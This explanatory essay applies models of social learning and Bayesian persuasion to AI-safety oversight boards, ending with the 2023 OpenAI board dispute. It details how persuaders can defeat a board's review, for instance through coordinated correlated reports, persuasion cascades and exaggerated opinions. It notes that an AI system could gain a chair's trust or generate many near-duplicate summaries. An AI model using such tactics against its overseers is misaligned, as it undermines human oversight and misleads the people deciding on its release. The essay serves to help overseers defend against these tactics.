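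Boards do make estimates of this kind, such as the financial damage a misused system could cause. Probabilities can't grow without limit in the same way, because they can't exceed 1. In any case, the benefit depends on the central person being an ordinary member whom nobody has singled out, but a persuader who follows the seeding rule has singled them out.

### When another target or a public statement works better

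The seeding rule assumes that members listen to whatever reaches them. If listening takes effort, the best target can change. In *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (2025), Sonin studies citizens who can either pay for a government's slanted news or hope to hear it from friends. The citizens are Bayesian and know how slanted the news is, so hearing the same item twice adds nothing. If the best-connected citizen buys the news, the others have less reason to buy it, and some never hear it. Some of the paper's results first appeared in *Persuasion on Networks*, a 2020 paper by Sonin and Georgy Egorov that the 2025 paper replaces.

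The same thing can happen on a chair-centred board. Suppose a company supplies a long report on a system that the members think is safe with probability 0.40. They approve the system if their belief that it is safe reaches one half. The company always reports a safe system as safe, but it also reports some unsafe ones as safe, and the members know how often. Reading the report takes effort that each member values at a tenth of a correct decision. Each link between the chair and another member carries the conclusion with probability one half.

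If only the chair reads the report, the company can pass off up to half of all unsafe systems as safe and the chair will still find it worth reading. Half of the other members never hear the conclusion, and the company wins 2.1 approvals out of five on average. If the four ordinary members read the report instead, the company can pass off only 37% of unsafe systems, because each member might otherwise skip it and wait to hear from colleagues through the chair. But nearly everyone learns the conclusion, and the company wins 3.1 approvals. The company can't get all five to read the report, because the chair is almost certain to hear the conclusion anyway.

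The chair is again the best target if the links carry the conclusion 90% of the time, but if they carry it only 5% of the time, the company does best when everyone reads. Sonin proves that on any star-shaped network, the central person is a reader only when information travels very badly or very well. This differs from the seeding rule because members decide for themselves whether to pay attention, which seems realistic for a busy board with a 300-page safety report. A persuader who ignores the chair may therefore still be acting strategically.

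A persuader may also do better by addressing everyone at once. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) compares a public statement with messages that start with a few chosen people and spread through a very large network. The persuader wants the evidence to reach sceptics but not believers, who already favour what the persuader wants and might change their minds if the evidence turned out badly. Starting with a few people doesn't achieve this when believers and sceptics have similar places in the network, because both are equally likely to receive what others pass on. Many people also receive nothing, since people in the model forward a message only if it has persuaded them. Zhang finds that the public statement is at least as good for a persuader who cares only about average support.

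There are two exceptions. Seeding can be better for a persuader who prefers steady, moderate support to a gamble, and it is better for any persuader if the sceptics are sufficiently better connected than the believers. A board with a sceptical chair resembles the second case, though Zhang's theorems concern networks of unlimited size, where the persuader can start with only a tiny share of the people.

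The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the seeding rule identifies the best single target for a persuader who can reach only a few people, while Zhang's persuader can reach everybody. Under DeGroot learning, a public statement that moves every member by 0.2 moves the final opinion by 0.2, slightly more than moving the chair alone by 0.5 would. A small board is easy to reach in full, so a slanted presentation to the whole board can be as dangerous as a private lunch with the chair. However, Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi show in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (2025) that public statements are the worst choice for a persuader who needs only a majority and can send each member a different message.

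### Seeding two people who know each other

When a persuader or an honest adviser informs several members, it can matter how close together those members are in the network. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends DeGroot learning to groups in which some members start with no opinion. Uninformed members adopt the average of the opinions they hear, and from then on their opinions count like anyone else's. According to *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018), which discusses an earlier version of the model, much information is lost if the first people informed are clustered together.

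A five-member board centred on its chair shows how the loss arises. Suppose two outside experts have independent findings, and each briefs one member while the other three know nothing. If the experts brief two ordinary members, both findings reach the rest of the board through the chair, and each has a weight of one half in the final opinion. If they brief the chair and one ordinary member, the three uninformed members hear the chair's finding first and adopt it. By the time the chair has taken in the second finding, four people hold opinions based mostly or partly on the first. The chair's finding ends up with a weight of 0.73 and the other with 0.27, which makes the board's answer about as accurate as if it had averaged 1.65 findings instead of two.

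Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan find that the clustering of informed members stops mattering if members say how sure they are as well as what they think. In their model, members combine what they hear by Bayes' rule but still treat every report as independent. A member who knows nothing says so, and one who has only just heard a finding passes it on with no more confidence than it deserves. The outcome then depends on each member's position and the quality of their information. On the board, the chair's finding still has an advantage, but its weight falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

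The drawback is rising overconfidence. Suppose all five members start with equally precise readings. After one round, the chair correctly has five readings' worth of confidence. This rises to thirteen after two rounds and forty-one after three, although the board still has only five readings in total. A persuader can also target members' confidence. An ordinary member who claims twice the precision of everyone else has as much influence as the chair, whether or not the claim is justified. Overseers who state their confidence should therefore also say what it rests on, so that colleagues can tell whether they are hearing new evidence or the same evidence again.

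### How influence itself can shift

So far the weights have stayed fixed while the persuader worked on opinions. Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks*, study people who work on the weights. Before each round, one randomly chosen member may spend effort on gaining a colleague's trust. If the effort is α, the member's share of the colleague's attention rises from m to

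(m + α) / (1 + α)

and the colleague's attention to everyone else, themselves included, shrinks by a factor of 1 + α. The new shares last into later rounds, so the effort keeps paying off after that conversation is over.

Suppose an ordinary member of the chair-centred board puts an effort of 0.5 into persuading the chair. The chair's attention to that member rises from 20% to 47%, and the member's influence weight more than doubles, from 0.154 to 0.341. The chair's weight falls only slightly, from 0.385 to 0.366. Most of the gain comes from the other three members, whose weights each drop from 0.154 to 0.098. They may not notice the change, since nobody has approached them and they listen exactly as before.

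Förster and colleagues prove that a member who makes the effort to persuade another always gains influence in the long run, while the person being persuaded can lose or gain it. The chair gains, for example, if the member persuading them listens almost only to the chair, because most of the influence that member receives then passes back to the chair. A chair in this position might have no reason to object.

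Such effort can make the group's final opinion more accurate if gaining trust is hard for everyone and the effort shifts influence towards members whose information had counted for too little. Förster and colleagues warn about someone who can gain trust easily. A company with a government-relations department is an obvious example, and so is an AI system that can answer the chair's questions at any hour. If members care only about opinions, the effort eventually stops because everyone's views become too similar for it to be worthwhile, though on a standing board it would start again with the next issue.

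Influence can also shift without anybody trying to change it. The DeGroot–Friedkin model follows a group through a sequence of issues. On each one, the members average their opinions until they agree. Each member then sees how much they influenced the result and gives their own opinion that much weight on the next issue. They divide the remaining weight among the others in the same proportions as before. As a result, the members who had the most influence on one issue are the least willing to defer on the next.

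On a fully connected board with equal weights nothing changes, and everyone stays at 0.2. On a chair-centred board the chair gradually takes over.

| Issue | Chair's influence weight | Each other member's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

If w is the combined weight of the four ordinary members, 1/w grows by 0.75 with every issue, so w approaches zero and the chair's weight approaches 1. By the sixth issue, moving the chair by 0.5 moves the board by 0.41, about twice as far as on the first issue. The board still has five voting members, but it offers little more protection than a single overseer.

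The model does not include whether the chair was right. A real chair who backed a release that went badly would probably lose some standing, so a board that reviews how its past decisions turned out should drift more slowly, if failures come to light. Replacing the chair also helps, but with a delay. If another member takes over after the sixth issue, the former chair is still self-assured enough to have the largest weight on the seventh, 0.42 against the new chair's 0.33. On the eighth, the former chair's weight falls to 0.16 and the new chair's rises to 0.54.

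## One source that speaks through many reports

A persuader who briefs a well-connected member relies on that member to repeat the message. Whoever writes the board's documents can repeat it directly by putting the same information into several of them. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a persuader with enough reports can almost always lead a reader to whatever belief the persuader wants, even if the reader understands each report correctly.

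The reader's only mistake is correlation neglect, which Enke and Zimmermann found in many of their participants. It can also affect decisions outside the laboratory. In *Correlation Neglect on Social Media*, Huang, Jiang and Lu (2025) showed Chinese students redundant posts criticising civil service jobs. These students were 11% less likely than a control group to register for the entrance exams.

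### How the reader combines the reports

Suppose the reader starts with a probability p(ω) for each possible state of the world ω, such as "the system is safe". Report i, read alone, would justify a belief of μ_i(ω). After m reports, the reader's belief in ω is proportional to

μ_1(ω) × μ_2(ω) × … × μ_m(ω) / p(ω)^(m−1)

and the reader scales the results so that the beliefs in all the states add up to 1.

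The reader multiplies together the beliefs that each report would justify on its own. Each of those beliefs already includes the starting belief, so the product contains it m times, and the division removes the m − 1 extra copies. If the reports were independent, this would correctly apply Bayes' rule.

When two states start out equally likely and all the reports are equally reliable, the formula reduces to counting. A favourable report multiplies the odds by some number and an unfavourable one divides them by the same number, so they cancel in pairs. Six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones have the same effect as two favourable reports alone.

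### A persuader who wants the opposite of the truth

Levy and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a persuader who wants to confuse. Applied to a board, the example has a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The persuader knows which, and wants an overseer to be at least two-thirds confident of the opposite. This is a demanding test because the persuader has to work against the evidence whichever way it points, though few real persuaders want this.

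The persuader decides how the reports will relate to the truth, and the overseer knows how reliable each one is. With a single report, the persuader's best choice is one that is right two thirds of the time. The overseer then believes it with two-thirds confidence, and the persuader succeeds in the one third of cases where the report is wrong. A less reliable report would be wrong more often but wouldn't convince the overseer enough.

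Two identical reports need to be right only 58.6% of the time. One such report justifies odds of 1.41 to 1, but the overseer counts it twice and squares the odds to get 2 to 1, a confidence of two thirds. The persuader now succeeds 41.4% of the time.

With more copies, the persuader can use even weaker reports. Ten identical reports need to be right only 51.7% of the time, so the persuader succeeds in 48.3% of cases. But the success rate stays below one half however many copies there are. A report that moves the overseer towards "safe" at all must appear more often when the system is safe than when it isn't. Every copy gives the same verdict, so the overseer is wrong only when that verdict is wrong, which must be less than half the time.

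The persuader does better with reports that sometimes disagree. Suppose there are three reports, each right two thirds of the time. If the system is safe, all three are favourable in half of cases, and only one is favourable in the other half. If the system is unsafe, the pattern is reversed. Over many cases, each report is right as often as the overseer expects. But whenever the reports split, the majority is wrong, and the overseer believes the wrong answer with two-thirds confidence.

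| Reports | How often each is right | Wrong reports when the persuader succeeds | Persuader succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 of 1 | 33% |
| 2, identical | 59% | 2 of 2 | 41% |
| 3, mixed | 67% | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| 10, mixed | 60% | 6 of 10 | 67% |

All four designs follow the same arithmetic:

success rate = error rate of each report / share of reports that are wrong when the persuader succeeds

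Each report can be wrong only as often as its known reliability allows, which limits how many errors the persuader can use. If the ten reports are copies, they must all be wrong at once for the persuader to succeed. If they are mixed, six wrong reports are enough, because a margin of two still takes the overseer's belief to 0.69. The four correct reports help to maintain the reports' known reliability. The persuader can send this mix in two thirds of cases and ten correct reports in the remaining third. Each report is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only a third of the time.

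With more reports, each one can be closer to a coin toss, because the overseer adds up many tiny pieces of evidence. The error rate therefore rises towards one half, while the share of wrong reports the persuader needs falls towards one half, so the ratio of the two approaches 1. With well-chosen reliability, the persuader would succeed 89% of the time with a hundred reports and 96% with a thousand.

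If each of a thousand reports is right 51% of the time, an overseer who thinks they are independent expects about 510 favourable reports for a safe system and 490 for an unsafe one. The persuader therefore has to change only about twenty reports to make one case look like the other.

The full theorem allows any number of possible states, and the persuader can choose a different target belief for each. As the number of reports grows, the probability that the reader's belief ends up as close to the target as the persuader wants approaches 1. Correlation neglect is unusual in allowing this much control. Levy and colleagues note that the persuader cannot take full control in a similar example by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara, where the reader has a mistaken prior instead of neglecting correlation.

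### A persuader who always wants approval

A company that wants its system released has an easier task, because it has no reason to mislead the board when the system is safe. Levy and colleagues prove that plain copying is then enough to bring the company's probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose the board thinks a system is safe with probability 0.40 and approves it if that probability reaches 0.50. The company always reports safe systems as safe and also reports some unsafe ones as safe, and the board knows how often. With one report, the company can get up to two thirds of unsafe systems approved. With five copies of the report that the board treats as independent, it can get 92% approved, and with ten copies 96%. A Bayesian board would count the five copies as one report, put the probability of safety at 0.42, and refuse approval.

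In these examples the persuader can choose how reliable the reports are, but a company often can't, because it relies on the existing reputation of a laboratory, a consultancy or a well-known academic. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study campaigns in which each source's reliability is fixed and a strategist can only coordinate what the sources publish.

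Mixing favourable and critical reports then helps even a persuader who always wants the same decision. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the board has ten reports that are each right 60% of the time. If the reports were identical, the company would win approval for 60% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Under the company's best design, exactly six reports are favourable whenever the system is safe. When it is unsafe, six are favourable in two thirds of cases and none in the rest. The company wins approval for every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones. Experienced overseers may be suspicious of a file with only favourable reports, but one with four critical reports can be just as coordinated.

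### How bad the worst case is

Levy and colleagues describe their theorem as a worst case. It assumes that the persuader commits in advance to how the reports will depend on the state, and keeps to the plan even when departing from it would help. A company with fixed test procedures partly meets this assumption, but one that can rewrite an embarrassing memo does not. The theorem also assumes that the reader perceives no correlation between the reports, whereas a board that gets five documents with the same company's logo will surely suspect some. It also lets the persuader use as many reports as it likes. With only a few, each has to carry more information, which limits how the persuader can combine them.

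The assumption about the supply of reports is becoming the most realistic of these, because a language model can quickly write a hundred differently worded summaries of one test run.

The model gives the reader an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the reader always knows how reliable each report is. Nobody knows that about a safety test invented last month. If a board thinks a report is right 80% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time, the company can mislead the board without any clever arrangement.

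The strongest answer to the theorem is in a footnote of the paper. In the three-report design, the number of favourable reports is one or three if the system is safe, and zero or two if it is unsafe, so a reader who knew the design would learn the truth every time. The same is true of the ten-report design, where a safe system produces ten or four favourable reports and an unsafe one produces none or six. The persuader therefore depends entirely on the reader not knowing the design. Copying is safer for the persuader in this respect, because a reader who recognises the copies learns only what one report contains.

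Overseers might also discover the arrangement from their own records. Ten independent reports that are each right 60% of the time would all agree in less than 1% of cases, but in the ten-report design they all agree in a third of cases. To check this, overseers only need to count how often all the reports agreed, without knowing which ones were right. They do need a few dozen comparable decisions. A panel that sees many small requests may have that many, but a board that approves two releases a year will not.

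### When a rival supplies reports too

A natural safeguard is to let critics submit their own reports. In the campaign model, if two strategists want opposite decisions and each controls half of the messages, their competition fully reveals the truth to Bayesian readers.

Readers who neglect correlation simply go with the side that has more messages, so each strategist's effort goes into cancelling out the other's. If there are n messages in total and each is right with probability p, the reader chooses wrongly with probability

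2n(1 − p)² / (n + 2)

For ten messages that are each right 60% of the time, this probability is 27%. It rises towards 32% as the number of messages grows, whereas with independent messages it would fall towards zero. A single strategist with all ten messages would produce a wrong decision 33% of the time, so adding a critic with just as many messages helps only a little. The model also slightly understates the error rate, because it assumes that readers with equal numbers of messages on each side make the right choice, perhaps after paying to check for themselves.

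People who hear only their own side do worse. Strategists can push the average beliefs of their two groups of supporters apart by up to 2(1 − p), or 0.8 if messages are right 60% of the time. *Social media and political polarisation* links this model to data on American voters, whose moderate and extreme groups began to develop differently in the mid-1990s. Many other things in American politics changed after that, so the data support the model only weakly. A board would resemble the model if its safety staff read only the critics' papers and its commercial staff read only the company's.

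Correlation neglect can sometimes help. *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behavior, and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015) finds that it can improve elections, because the stronger beliefs it produces lead some people to vote on the evidence instead of their political preferences. An overseer who usually votes with their department might likewise change sides if the evidence seemed overwhelming. But nobody in Levy and Razin's model arranges the evidence to mislead voters.

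### When members pass the report on

So far the persuader has had to produce the copies, but when group members talk to one another, one report is enough because they spread it themselves. In *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2021) ask whether more connections between people make a biased source more or less honest.

In their model, a newspaper knows whether the government is competent and wants at least half of a very large electorate to support it. The newspaper sends every voter the same report. Each voter also has an independent reading of the government's competence, forms an opinion from the two, and shares that opinion with friends. A voter who combines their own opinion with those of four friends therefore draws on five independent readings, but counts the newspaper's report five times.

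The newspaper always praises a competent government. Its slant is the share of incompetent governments that it praises as well, and it chooses the highest slant at which half of the voters still believe the praise enough to vote for an incompetent government. If every voter hears m opinions, the condition that Denter and colleagues derive comes down to

slant = e^(−2μ²) × A^(−1/m)

where μ measures how informative the voters' own readings are. A measures how much persuading they need at the start. It is above 1 if they would vote against the government without further information, and below 1 if they would support it. When the formula gives more than 100%, the newspaper can praise every government.

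Suppose each voter's own reading of the government is right 60% of the time, and voters support the government if they think it is more likely than not to be competent. Sceptical voters start out assigning a probability of 0.40 to the government being competent, and favourable voters 0.60.

| Opinions each voter hears | Slant, sceptical voters | Slant, favourable voters | Slant, sceptical Bayesian voters |
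|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (their own) | 59% | 100% | 59% |
| 2 | 72% | 100% | 52% |
| 5 | 81% | 95% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 90% | 5% |
| No limit | 88% | 88% | 0% |

More connections increase the slant if voters start out opposed to what the newspaper wants, and reduce it if they start out in favour. As voters hear from more people, the independent readings and the copies of the report increase at the same rate, but the starting belief stays the same size and so matters less. With sceptical voters, the newspaper has to be fairly honest to overcome their starting belief, so it can slant the report more as that belief loses importance. With favourable voters, the starting belief helps the newspaper persuade them, and as that help shrinks the report has to be more credible.

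For Bayesian voters, more conversation always makes the newspaper more honest, because they gather more readings but still count its report only once. A board gets closer to this Bayesian result if its members share what they know independently of the company's report and discuss the report separately.

The harm also depends on whether people keep counting repetitions indefinitely. Denter and colleagues show that if voters eventually stop giving weight to further copies, the slant falls to zero as the number of connections grows. This matches the experiment with posts about modified crops, where confidence levelled off after the first few posts from the same expert. If voters keep counting a fixed fraction of the copies, some slant remains.

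Requiring a larger majority helps when voters hear only a few opinions. When sceptical voters each hear five, requiring 80% support instead of half reduces the slant from 81% to 67%. With unlimited connections, though, the slant reaches 88% under every voting rule. Better evidence of the voters' own lowers that limit. If their readings were right 80% of the time instead of 60%, it would fall to 24%.

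A board of five won't reproduce these percentages, because a couple of unlucky readings can change its vote. But the same double counting can occur, and on a chair-centred board it affects the chair most. After one round of discussion, the chair has heard the company's report through five people, and each other member has heard it through only two. The chair therefore has the most independent evidence but also the most copies of the report to discount.

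### Counting the sources in a safety file

The documents used to make a decision about an AI system often have a common origin. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself, with outside organisations testing some areas. The card also includes a review by Claude of the alignment assessment, the part that examines whether the model behaves as intended. An overseer who read the card, an internal summary of it and Claude's review could easily think that three sources agreed, although much of the evidence in all three would come from the same tests.

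Someone who works from a company's material can still add to it by reasoning independently. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research. It relied partly on material Anthropic supplied, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such a review is more useful to a board than another summary, though it can't reveal a flaw in data that METR had to take on trust.

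Statisticians have a rough way to measure overlap. If n sources make errors whose average correlation is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten such judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss. Ignoring the overlap can turn a weak result into an apparently solid one. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, treating every judge's vote as independent showed one set of answers to be significantly better, while a test that allowed for the overlap did not.

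The effective number helps an overseer spot an inflated file, but it can't show whether somebody arranged the overlap. In the ten-report design that misleads an overseer two thirds of the time, the average error correlation is 0.26, so by the formula the ten reports are worth three independent ones. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among ordinary judges that nobody had coordinated. They warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority is right, and that both which sources fail together and how often they do so matter.

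An overseer can first ask which test runs each document draws on, then count the runs instead of the documents. This avoids counting copies and summaries as separate evidence, but two separate runs can still miss the same faults if the same team designed both or the same model graded them. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing all the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to see which ones make the same mistakes. A board could ask for safety evaluations to be checked the same way, using older systems whose faults are now known, though this would reveal less about faults that no earlier system had.

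## A sponsor who approaches board members one at a time

The persuaders described so far benefit from members' mistakes, such as counting the same opinion twice. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, show how a persuader can also gain by choosing which members examine the evidence, even when every member is a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

The persuader is a sponsor who wants a group to approve a proposal. The sponsor has a detailed report and decides who receives it and in what order. The sponsor can withhold the report but can't falsify it, and a member who studies it learns for certain whether the proposal is good by their own standards. Studying the report takes time and effort, and nobody else can check whether a member has done it.

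### When an overseer reads the report

Suppose an overseer gains 1 if a good release goes ahead, loses 1 if a bad one does, and gets 0 if the board refuses. Reading the report reduces the overseer's payoff by 0.2. If p is the probability that the release is good, an overseer who approves it without reading the report can expect p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.5. An overseer who reads the report and approves only a good release can expect p − 0.2, which is positive when p is above 0.2 and better than approving without reading when p is below 0.8.

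| Probability that the release is good | With the report | Without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Rejects without reading | Rejects |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Reads, then decides | Rejects |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Reads, then decides | Approves |
| Above 0.8 | Approves without reading | Approves |

If G is the gain from a good release, L the loss from a bad one and c the effort of reading, the three thresholds are c/G, L/(G + L) and 1 − c/L. If L were nine times G, an overseer would have to be 90% confident that a release was good to approve it unread.

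A sponsor who faces a single overseer who starts at 0.45 has to hand over the report and wins approval 45% of the time. If the overseer starts at 0.55, the sponsor does better by withholding the report, because the overseer would prefer to read it but will approve without it.

### One endorsement in place of two readings

Suppose a board has two members, an engineer and a lawyer, who each have a veto and judge the release by different standards. The engineer thinks it is good with probability 0.45, and the lawyer with probability 0.40. The probability that it is good by both standards is 0.30. Neither member would approve it unread.

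If both read the report, the release passes 30% of the time. The sponsor does better by giving the report only to the engineer, who approves 45% of the time. When the engineer approves, the probability that the release is also good by the lawyer's standards rises to 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, so the lawyer approves without reading the report. The release then passes 45% of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

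The lawyer has made no mistake, because approving on the engineer's word is worth 0.15 to the lawyer on average, which is better than refusing. But a third of the approved releases fall short of the lawyer's standards, which the second veto was presumably meant to prevent.

The lawyer would still prefer to read the report after hearing the engineer's endorsement, but the sponsor doesn't offer it. The engineer could pass on a copy but has no reason to, because the lawyer might veto a release that the engineer knows to be good. The sponsor therefore doesn't need to keep the two apart. Caillaud and Tirole admit that this result is fragile. If the report left the engineer in some doubt, for example, the engineer might share it to get a second opinion.

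If the lawyer could insist on seeing the report, the lawyer's expected gain would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, while the engineer's would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, so the two members might disagree about whether the lawyer should read it. People outside the board who rely on both standards have a clearer interest in a second reading. Cutting the engineer off from the sponsor wouldn't help the two members overall. The sponsor would give the report to the lawyer instead, and the engineer would approve on the lawyer's word. The lawyer's expected gain would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, but the engineer's would fall from 0.25 to 0.20.

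A sponsor may also know more about the release than the members do. Members can then treat an offer to skip the report as a bad sign, which in some cases forces the sponsor to let both members read it.

### Like-minded members and extra vetoes

The cascade works because a release that is good for the engineer is usually good for the lawyer too. If their standards were unrelated, the release would be good for both with probability 0.45 × 0.40, or 0.18. The lawyer would learn nothing from the engineer's endorsement, so both would have to read. But the engineer's expected benefit from reading would be only 0.18, because the lawyer might still veto the release, and that is less than the 0.2 of effort that reading takes. The engineer therefore wouldn't read, and the release would never pass.

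With an overlap of 0.21, the engineer's endorsement would raise the lawyer's belief only to 0.47, but the lawyer's endorsement would raise the engineer's to 0.53. The sponsor would then give the report to the lawyer and win 40% of the time. At an overlap of 0.225 or more, the engineer's endorsement is enough to persuade the lawyer, and the sponsor wins 45% of the time. Like-minded members help the sponsor even though neither has become more favourable to the release.

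A more favourable member can hurt the sponsor's chances. If the engineer started at 0.65 and the two members remained as like-minded as before, the release would pass 65% of the time. If the engineer started at 0.70, an endorsement would leave the lawyer at 0.49, just short of approving, so the lawyer would have to read the report and the release would pass only 40% of the time. An engineer who started above 0.80 would endorse the release without reading, so the endorsement would carry no information. When a colleague recommends approval, overseers should ask whether the colleague read the report and how likely they were to approve anyway.

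Adding a veto can also help the sponsor. Suppose half of all potential overseers think a release has a 35% chance of meeting their standards, and the other half, who are stricter, think it has an 18% chance. Any release that meets the stricter standards also meets the others. A stricter overseer who decides alone never opens the report, so the sponsor wins 17.5% of the time when the board is one randomly chosen overseer. With two such overseers, each with a veto, the sponsor wins 26% of the time, because the board is more likely to include someone willing to read the report, whose endorsement then persuades the other. Nearly half of the releases that a stricter overseer approves on a colleague's endorsement fail that overseer's own standards.

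On a larger board, the sponsor often does better by first approaching someone other than the member with the deciding vote. Suppose five members vote by majority and think a release is good with probabilities 0.85, 0.65, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, and a release that satisfies any member also satisfies everyone more favourable. The sponsor needs the vote of the member at 0.35, who would approve 35% of the time after reading the report. If the member at 0.65 reads it first, the sponsor's chance of winning rises to 65%, because that member's endorsement would raise the deciding member's belief to 0.54. Starting with the member at 0.85 wouldn't help, because that member wouldn't read the report. The best member to persuade first is therefore the most favourable one whose endorsement still influences the others, whereas under averaging it was the best connected.

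### When nobody knows who has read the report

After the engineer's endorsement, the lawyer's belief was 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 needed for approval. Caillaud and Tirole show that a sponsor can exploit this kind of gap by leaving members unsure whether anyone has read the report.

Suppose two members each think a release is good for them with probability 0.40, and it is good for both with probability 0.30. If one of them openly reads the report, the release passes 40% of the time. The sponsor could instead draw lots in secret, so that each member has a one-third chance of receiving the report and nobody receives it the remaining third of the time. A member without the report knows that the other may have read it and approved the release. This raises the member's belief that the release is good to exactly 0.5, which is just enough to approve. The release now passes 60% of the time,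 and in more than half of those cases nobody has read the report.

Board members can defeat the scheme by asking each other before the vote whether they have the report, provided they answer honestly. Two members who discover that neither has read it will both refuse.

Uncertainty about who was approached first can also make overseers read more. Suppose the harm from a bad release is nine times the benefit from a good one. Two members each think the release is good for them with probability 0.19, but if it is good for one, it is good for the other with probability 0.92. Neither would read the report if they knew they were first. If the sponsor hides the order, each knows that the other may already have read the report and approved the release, which makes reading worthwhile. The release passes about 17% of the time, always after both members have read the report and found the release good.

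### When sharing reports helps the persuader

A persuader who can write a different report for each member has more options. Kerman and colleagues study members who see only their own report and those of the people they talk to. The members are Bayesian and know the persuader's rule for sending reports.

In the paper's main example, a company needs five of nine clients to adopt a product. Each client initially believes there is a 1/3 chance that the product is good, and adopts it if that belief reaches 1/2. If the product is good, the company sends everyone a favourable report. If it is bad, 90% of the time the company sends favourable reports to five randomly chosen clients and unfavourable ones to the other four. A favourable report raises a client's belief to exactly 1/2, so the company gets the five adoptions it needs with probability 14/15, or about 93%.

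If eight of the clients compare reports in pairs, the company's chance of winning falls to 89%. Two clients whose reports disagree know that the product is bad, so the company has to treat each pair as a unit. If all nine instead stand in a circle and each compares reports with two neighbours, the company's chance goes back up to 93%, even though there is more than twice as much sharing. Paired clients see the same reports, but everyone in the circle sees a report that their neighbour doesn't, so the company can influence them separately again. If everyone shares with everyone, the company wins only 67% of the time.

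The same model gives the following results for a company that needs three of five board votes for approval, when the members think the system is safe with probability 1/3.

| Who shares reports | Company wins approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 89% |
| Each member with two neighbours, in a circle | 89% |
| Each member with the chair only | 78% |
| Everyone with everyone | 67% |

On the chair-centred board, the company's best plan is to tell the chair nothing useful. If the system is unsafe, the company sends favourable reports to three of the four ordinary members two thirds of the time. The chair sees that the reports conflict and votes against, but loses three to two because the chair has shared only his or her own uninformative report with the other members. If the chair circulated all five reports, the company's chances would fall to 67%.

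Kerman and colleagues draw on earlier work for a result that implies that if the chair already sees every report, extra sharing among the other members can't help the company. Sharing is riskier when each member compares notes with a few colleagues and nobody sees every report, because members may feel well informed while the company loses nothing.

### Overstating an opinion to be heard

So far, members have either passed on real evidence or endorsed a release they knew was good by their own standards. Members who want to sway their colleagues may also overstate their opinions. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) models speakers who want their listeners to adopt their opinion. A listener who hears the true opinion moves only part of the way towards it, so the speaker exaggerates to make up the difference.

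Opinions in the model run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. A speaker multiplies their real opinion by

ξ = Σw / Σw²

where each w is the share of attention that one listener gives to the speaker. If every listener gives the same share, ξ is simply 1/w. On a chair-centred board, the other members give the chair half of their attention, so the chair doubles their own opinion. The chair gives each ordinary member one fifth, so ordinary members multiply theirs by five. If 0.5 counts as neutral, an ordinary member who privately puts the probability of safety at 0.55 will state 0.75. The chair would state 0.60. On a fully connected board, where everyone gets one fifth of each colleague's attention, the chair would exaggerate as much as the others.

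Naive listeners take these statements at face value. Suppose the chair privately starts at 0.90 and the other four members at 0.40. The chair claims to be certain that the system is safe, and the others claim to be certain that it isn't. After one round, the chair drops to 0.18 and the others rise to 0.70, so the board would approve by four votes to one. After another round, the chair is at 0.84 and the others are at 0.35, so the board would refuse by the same margin. The majority keeps switching as long as the discussion lasts, so whoever chooses when to vote decides the outcome. Real members would surely notice such swings and start to discount what they hear.

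Bayesian listeners aren't fooled by exaggeration because they discount it from the start, but they can't recover a speaker's exact opinion. If a precise figure could move them, speakers would inflate it, so only broad positions are credible. If opinions are evenly spread between 0 and 1 before the discussion, all ordinary members above about 0.53 sound the same to a Bayesian chair, as do all those below about 0.47, however many positions the chair distinguishes. If members say only "for" or "against", the chair can infer only an average opinion of 0.75 for those in favour and 0.25 for those against.

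Munif and colleagues assume that speakers are not reluctant to misstate their views, so the model probably overstates the problem. It also assumes that everyone hears the same message. A speaker who could talk to each listener separately would exaggerate most to the least attentive, and two listeners who compared notes would find they had heard different versions.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

Former directors of OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, have made a more serious allegation about private conversations with board members. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a director. He returned within days, after employees threatened to leave.

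Helen Toner, an OpenAI director and AI policy researcher, had co-published a paper that October comparing the company's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Altman allegedly met board members one at a time, seeking to have her replaced. When the directors talked to each other, they reportedly realised he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. A source said he had tried to play them off against each other. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted".

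Toner made a similar allegation publicly in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she said Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

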